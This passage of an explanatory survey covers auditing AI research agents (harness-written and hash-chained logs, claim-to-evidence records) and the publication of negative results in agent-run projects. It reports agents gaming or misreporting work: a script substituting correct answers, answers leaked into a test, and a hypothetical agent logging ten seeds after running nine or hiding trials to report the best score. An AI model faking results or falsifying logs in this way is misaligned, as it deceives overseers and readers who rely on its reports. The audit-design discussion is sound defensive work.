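A journal that rejected papers over a major criticism would therefore often have rejected them for a problem that did not change the conclusion. If it had ignored the minor criticisms, it would have missed 24 that did change the conclusion. The scripts could contain mistakes too, but other people can inspect and rerun them, which they can't do with a referee's general impression.

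Sometimes reading the code was enough to find serious problems. When the referees stopped work because their computing credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor warned the other agents, one of them checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

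### The cost of running the work again

According to Maier, the agents' journal paid $52.65 for 1,408 text-only reviews, or less than four cents each. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) points out that a full review of code and data takes much more work, because the reviewer has to rebuild the software environment, run everything and often fix bugs. Many conferences don't have enough people to do this.

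How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer repeats. Recalculating an average from saved results takes seconds, while retraining a model may take days. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* did all its computing on a laptop, so repeating a whole study was practical. A reviewer from a different model family reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper.

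Using a different model family is a sensible precaution. Maier reports that many of the agents in the 936-agent project ran on the same model families and shared blind spots.

### What an audit cannot find

An auditor can examine only recorded trials. If an agent ran 100 trials and logged 40, its log may look the same as that of an agent that ran only 40. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may not work for faults that leave no sign in the logs or for deliberate attempts to hide faults.

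The risk is greater if the agent writes its own log, as in Karpathy's loop, where the agent adds each line to `results.tsv`. Suppose an agent runs nine seeds but records ten, then reports ten in its paper. The paper matches the log, so an auditor who compares them will find nothing wrong. The claim checker would miss the false count even if the log were accurate, because it doesn't check whole numbers.

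A number can also match its logs and still come from a bad experiment. In one of Maier's examples, agents studying whether AI systems could improve themselves plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance. Every point on such a graph could trace to a saved file, but the graph would still be meaningless.

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) proposes a scale for how confident readers can be that an AI has not accidentally changed an analysis's output files. It explicitly does not address whether the results are accurate. An auditor also needs to separate file integrity from accuracy, and someone who understands the subject still has to judge the experiment.

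### Logs that the harness writes

A log is more trustworthy if the harness writes it instead of the agent. The harness already runs the agent's commands, so it can save each command, its start time and its output before the agent sees the result. The agent then can't leave out a disappointing trial or record a better score than it got.

This works only if the harness can recognise a trial. An agent could write a script that trains a model with 20 different seeds and prints only the best score. The harness would record one command and one score, and 19 trials would be missing.

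The harness can reduce this gap by keeping the scoring program and the evaluation data out of the agent's reach, so that the agent has to request every score and each request creates a log entry. An auditor can also compare the log with the total computing time. If a run used 100 hours on a graphics processor and the logged trials account for 60, the agent spent 40 hours on unlogged work. That work may have been harmless debugging, but the auditor can ask about it.

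Both measures seem likely to help, but nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how much more an auditor finds in a log written by the harness than in one written by the agent.

Rules about failure can also make logs more complete. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a system in which every attempt has a budget. An agent that uses up its budget must stop and announce that it has failed, and the failure goes into a ledger beside the successful results. The system also keeps a numbered list of the design errors it has caught, whose numbering reached 256 over two weeks of work on mathematics in July 2026.

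Numbering the entries makes deletions easier to notice because each deletion leaves a gap. This list has one gap, at number 79, and the paper explains that the system never assigned that number. Without the explanation, a reader couldn't tell whether the number had been skipped or an error had been deleted.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

An *append-only* log lets people and programs add entries but not change or remove them. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents publish claims and challenge each other's. Any agent can see an entry's contents, creator and creation time, and the platform provides no command for changing the entry.

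This protects entries from the agents that use the platform, but not necessarily from whoever controls the underlying storage. A *hash chain* can reveal changes of that kind. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

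The procedure *H* calculates each entry's fingerprint. If someone changes the score in entry 12 of a 100-entry log, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches its contents. Recalculating it would change the fingerprint of entry 13, and so on through entry 100.

An agent with full access to the log could recalculate all 89 fingerprints from entry 12 onwards. The harness therefore needs to regularly send the latest fingerprint, for example once an hour, to a place where the agent can't change it. An auditor can then recalculate the chain and compare it with the saved fingerprints. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) cites Agent Flight Recorder, a system that uses a blockchain to make changes to an agent's record detectable.

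A hash chain can show that someone changed a log entry, but it can't show whether the entry was true when the agent wrote it or whether the agent ran trials it never logged.

Fingerprints can also fix a plan in advance. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), AI agents helped design and run the experiments, and the researchers took several precautions against the agents' mistakes. They saved a fingerprint of each experiment's plan before opening its seeds. They tested every analysis script on cases with known answers before using it on the results. A script then produced every number in the paper from the logged files, and an automated check compared the paper's numbers with those files.

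### Linking claims to evidence

The claim checker has to guess where a number came from by comparing words. This would be unnecessary if the agent or harness recorded the source when the agent wrote the number. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for such records.

In their format, every important claim in a paper has its own entry in an append-only log, with a link to the evidence and the exact value used. Drafts, experiments, checks and human interventions have entries too. One of their examples concerns a wrong number:

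1. The agent writes a fourth draft, which gives a result as 87.4.
2. A program takes this claim out of the draft and stores it as claim 23.
3. The claim's entry links it to the measurements from run 7.
4. A checking program finds 84.7 in those measurements, and records both numbers and a failed check.

If the agent then corrects the paper, the log gains a new claim, but the old claim and the failed check remain. A reviewer could also list every claim in the final draft that lacks evidence, or every candidate that the agent discarded. This would help reveal post-hoc selection, provided the agent had logged the discarded candidates.

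Some evidence, such as patient records or a company's data, has to stay private. Yin and colleagues would let people remove the contents of a file but not the entry showing that it existed. A reader could then tell private evidence from missing evidence.

An agent could still link a claim to the wrong experiment, but a program or a person would have a specific file and value to check instead of thousands of possible matches.

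*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes ARATest, a tool that attaches a test to each claim, which a computer can run to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The tool builds on the packages of files that *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposed as a replacement for papers, where each claim already comes with the conditions under which it applies and a description of what would disprove it. Because an agent could write an easy test for a difficult claim, ARATest keeps the original claim beside the test so that a reviewer can see whether they match.

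Yin and colleagues' proposed format is still a design, and they have not shown that it helps reviewers. They suggest giving people AI-written papers with and without these records, then measuring how quickly readers find unsupported claims and whether they agree about what went wrong. They also want the baseline to be the best records that labs already keep, since almost any new format would seem good compared with a poor log.

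## Whether negative results from agents are published and cited

Even if an agent logs a negative result, reports it accurately and passes an audit, the result will help nobody outside the project unless someone publishes it. Human researchers rarely publish their negative results, so agents start from a low baseline rate of publication.

### How rarely people publish negative results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

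Some of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, possibly because researchers doubted the original results. That explains only a little of the gap. According to the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, when direct replications were excluded, 96% of standard reports and 50% of registered reports had positive results.

*Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons that found smaller gaps, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues. Both grouped registered reports with other preregistered studies.

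| Comparison | Positive results, ordinary papers | Positive results, preregistered papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 96% | 44% (registered reports only) |
| Toth and colleagues | 66% | 48% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 79% | 64% |

The share of positive results in ordinary papers ranges from 66% to 96%, so it depends heavily on which papers researchers sample and what they count as positive. But positive results were less common with preregistration in all three comparisons.

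Null results are also scarce in political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify the abstracts of 39,820 statistical articles. Of these, 94% reported a significant result and 1.7% reported only null results. Among preregistered articles, 6.3% reported only null results.

They also estimated how common null results ought to be. The average test in political science has about a 25% chance of detecting a real effect, which is called its *power*. If three-quarters of hypotheses are true, the probability that a test gives a null result is

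1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

A study with five independent tests would then find nothing significant 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To match the published record, only about 4% of those studies could have a published abstract that mentions a null result. The share of true hypotheses is a guess, but other plausible values led to the same broad conclusion.

Briggs and colleagues can't tell from their data whether authors or journals are responsible. They cite a study of survey experiments in which null results went unpublished largely because the researchers never wrote them up. An agent can write up a result in minutes, so this obstacle, at least, should be smaller.

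### How registered reports work

Henderson and Chambers (2022), in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*, describe a process with two rounds of review:

1. The researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they carry out the study.
2. Reviewers judge the plan and may ask for changes. If the journal approves the plan, it commits itself to publishing the study whatever the outcome.
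3. The researchers register the approved plan and follow it. They must disclose any departure, and ask the editor before making a substantial one.
4. They add the results and conclusions. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the conclusions are valid.

A good plan also checks that the experiment can detect an effect. For example, an agent testing a new training method could also test a change already known to help. If the experiment failed to detect that improvement too, finding no benefit from the new method would be little evidence that the method doesn't work.

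More than 300 journals offered registered reports by 2022. The format would suit the final confirmation of an agent's result better than the search that led to it, because an agent trying 100 edits in a night can't wait for reviewers to approve each one.

A journal would also need to know that the agent had not run the experiment first and submitted the plan only after seeing a good result. People can cheat this way too, but it is much easier when the experiment takes five minutes. A log written by the harness, starting well before the submission, would help the journal check for this.

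### The Society of AI Scientists

Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for sharing and discussing papers, led the 936-agent project described earlier. Their paper, *A Society of AI Scientists*, appeared in November 2026. According to Maier's summary, the project lasted twelve weeks and grew from one laboratory to five and then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, while the agents were responsible under the rules for coding, debugging and editing.

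The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, produced 936 studies with code and data. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most of their experiments trained or tested fairly small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to output files. Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from these files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them.

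The project began giving negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies (about 212) reported support for their main hypothesis.

That is about half the rate in the registered reports, though the fields and questions were very different. A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because the agents may have tested many poor ideas or run experiments too small to show that an idea worked. If every negative result earns full credit, an agent can also earn credit by testing ideas that nobody expected to work.

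The agents' studies of *continual learning*, which is training a model on new tasks without losing its earlier abilities, give some reason for concern. Of 125 such studies, 11% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of 166 human papers on the subject. The agents mostly diagnosed problems in test set-ups they had built themselves. But the human papers had all been selected by major conferences, which tend to favour new methods that work. The 76% is therefore partly due to people's unsuccessful work being left out, and the agents would compare better with everything that people tried.

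### Why credit may not explain the citations

The equal citation rates are encouraging, but the credit rule may not have caused them. Maier mentions no comparison group of laboratories that kept a different rule. The project was also growing, so the agents, topics and available papers could have changed along with the credit rule.

Agents that chose their references at random would cite negative and positive studies equally often, on average, so equal citation rates do not show that agents valued negative results. Citation chains in the project were no deeper than a random baseline would predict, which suggests that agents did not build much on one another's work.

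Even if the rule mattered, it may have worked as an instruction rather than as an incentive. People want credit because it leads to jobs and grants, but an agent told that negative results count equally might infer that it should cite them. A sentence in its prompt asking it to cite them could have the same effect.

A better test would randomly assign some laboratories to credit positive and negative results equally and others to reward only positive results. Researchers could then compare what the agents in each group published and cited, and check whether later studies used the negative results to avoid repeating a failure.

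A second project, Research City, gives credit at an earlier stage. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes the project, which has had about ten thousand agents. Its laboratories earn credit for their proposals before anyone knows the results, as in a registered report. A proposal to test a claim can therefore win funding whether or not the claim turns out to be true.

The agents' papers include negative results and a failed prediction. When several laboratories tested the same claim without communicating, their answers differed, and the project recorded the disagreement and invited proposals to settle it. A negative result could still damage a laboratory's reputation, depending on what counts as a success in its record. The project has completed only a few rounds, and no outside reviewers have assessed the papers.

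### Null results that agents misread

The agents in the 936-agent project published null results but often misinterpreted them. Maier reports that 552 of their abstracts contained null results, and 68% of those treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect.

Suppose an agent tests a new prompt that truly raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 75%. It tries the old prompt on 100 questions and the new one on another 100. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the difference must reach about 12.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. The agent has only about a 12% chance of detecting the improvement.

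If the scores are 72% and 74%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 10-point loss to a 14-point gain. This result is inconclusive in the sense used earlier for trial logs. The agent can't conclude that the prompt has no effect, because the data are also compatible with a large benefit or serious harm.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the agent would need about 1,250 questions per prompt, or usually fewer if it tested both prompts on the same questions. If the scores with 1,250 questions were 72.0% and 72.4%, the interval for the difference would run from about −3.1 to +3.9 points. The agent could reasonably say that it had ruled out a gain of 5 points, although a smaller gain would still be possible.

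People make the same mistake at least as often. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles misread it as an absence of effect, including in softer wording such as "the groups were similar", and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raise the possibility that the study missed a real effect. An earlier study they cite is a closer comparison with the agents because it looked only at abstracts, and it found the error in 72%.

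Agents therefore seem to be about as bad at interpreting null results as psychologists are. Misreadings could spread faster among agents, though, because they can read and act on thousands of abstracts. If they cite null results as often as positive ones, they will also often cite null results that the original agent misread.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Most of the negative results in the 936-agent project came from hypotheses that failed. A researcher can also predict no effect from the start. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a *substantive null hypothesis* in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. In one example, the human authors predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not affect their feelings towards the opposing party. GPT-4o, given the same question, predicted that more content from the other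 side would make those feelings warmer.

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine, and extracted the question and background from each. They then asked 26 language models to propose as many hypotheses as the authors had. The authors proposed a substantive null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, while nearly every model did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did.

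The gap persisted when the models received fuller introductions or could search the web. But the prompt asked for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, and a model trained on the published literature might reasonably interpret this as a request for positive ones. The authors also had preliminary results and experience that the models lacked. Many of the models are now old, and agents that run their own experiments may behave differently.

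The published literature is one plausible cause, since models learn from papers that leave out most null results. Further training to follow instructions might add to the problem by making models too agreeable. Bao and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. Two proposed far fewer null hypotheses afterwards, but the third proposed slightly more, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed.

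They also searched the abstracts of about 39 million papers in medicine and social science, published from 2010 to 2025, for any statement of no effect, relationship or difference. The share of papers with no such statement had been falling, but it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where more papers use or study AI.

The timing suggests that language models may have caused the change, but it can't prove it. Bao and colleagues don't know which authors used a model, or what for. Models may have suggested fewer null hypotheses, or led researchers towards questions with large datasets, where real effects are easier to detect. Changes unrelated to AI could also have contributed. The abstracts often don't show whether a null statement was a prediction or a finding, and a paper may report null results only in its main text.

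The researchers tested one explanation, that AI editing removes null statements. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, and the rate of null statements stayed the same. This is weak evidence about medicine, because the abstracts came from a site where most papers are in computing and mathematics. The test also doesn't cover authors who ask a model to make a paper more exciting.

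Political science shows no similar rise so far. In the data from Briggs and colleagues, 17% of abstracts mentioned a null result in 2015–2019 and 19% in 2020–2024. But the later period includes almost three years before ChatGPT's release, so the average could hide a recent fall.

### A conference for agents' papers

Most journals and conferences don't accept AI systems as authors. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. It received 253 complete submissions, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). Three language models reviewed each one, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

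Trehan and Chopra's paper was among them, so work done largely by agents could at least find a venue. But the organisers don't say how many submitted or accepted papers had negative results, so we can't tell whether a negative result made acceptance less likely.

The AI reviewers disagreed widely about the papers' quality. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but a human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left some experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results.

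Human reviewers may also reject negative results for being dull. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*) that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". That standard is reasonable for choosing conference talks, but applying it to every negative result would leave most of them unpublished, including uninteresting ones that could save other people time.

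### The risk of flooding readers

If agents published every failure, there would be too many papers for anyone to read. In the autoresearch run on Garry's List, the agent discarded 68 of its 83 changes. If 1,000 people each ran a loop like this overnight and published a paper on every discarded change, they would produce 68,000 papers.

Agents can already produce research faster than their operators can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran groups of agents that wrote research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas within weeks. They estimate that a full review would take them months.

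AI reviewers are not yet good at sorting through the excess. Bao and colleagues asked scientists and language models to rate the same AI-generated hypotheses. The models rated almost everything as fairly good, and the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The text-only referees in the 936-agent project also often failed to distinguish serious flaws from harmless ones.

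One response is to limit papers by the amount of reviewing available. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, describes MoltJournal, a site where agents must earn credits to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. This should keep the number of papers roughly in line with the number of reviews, although it doesn't guarantee that either will be good.

Most failures don't need to become papers. They could go into a searchable registry, as *Negative Result Repository* proposes, where an agent could look up similar attempts before starting an experiment. With good search, a registry with a million entries would be no harder to use than one with a thousand. A full paper would still make sense when many people care about the question and the experiment was large enough to answer it.

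*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents need such sharing more than people do. Agents built on similar models and trained on the same literature are likely to pursue the same ideas, so they may waste computing time on the same dead ends. The agents in the nine-agent system described earlier did duplicate one another's work when they kept private records.

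Agents can easily write up failures, but their owners may have no reason to share them. A company that has spent $100,000 on a failed idea might prefer that its competitors waste money on it too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests describing experiments in a common format, so that an agent could check for overlap with earlier work without seeing the outcome. This would protect the company's results, but the agent would learn only that someone had tried the idea, not whether it had failed.

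A registry could also spread misread null results. Suppose ten agents independently run the 100-question test of the prompt that improves accuracy from 70% to 75%. Typically, eight or nine will get a non-significant result. If they record only "no effect", a later agent will see what looks like strong evidence against a prompt that works. Recording the number of correct answers and the test conditions would let the later agent combine all ten experiments and have about a 70% chance of detecting the improvement.
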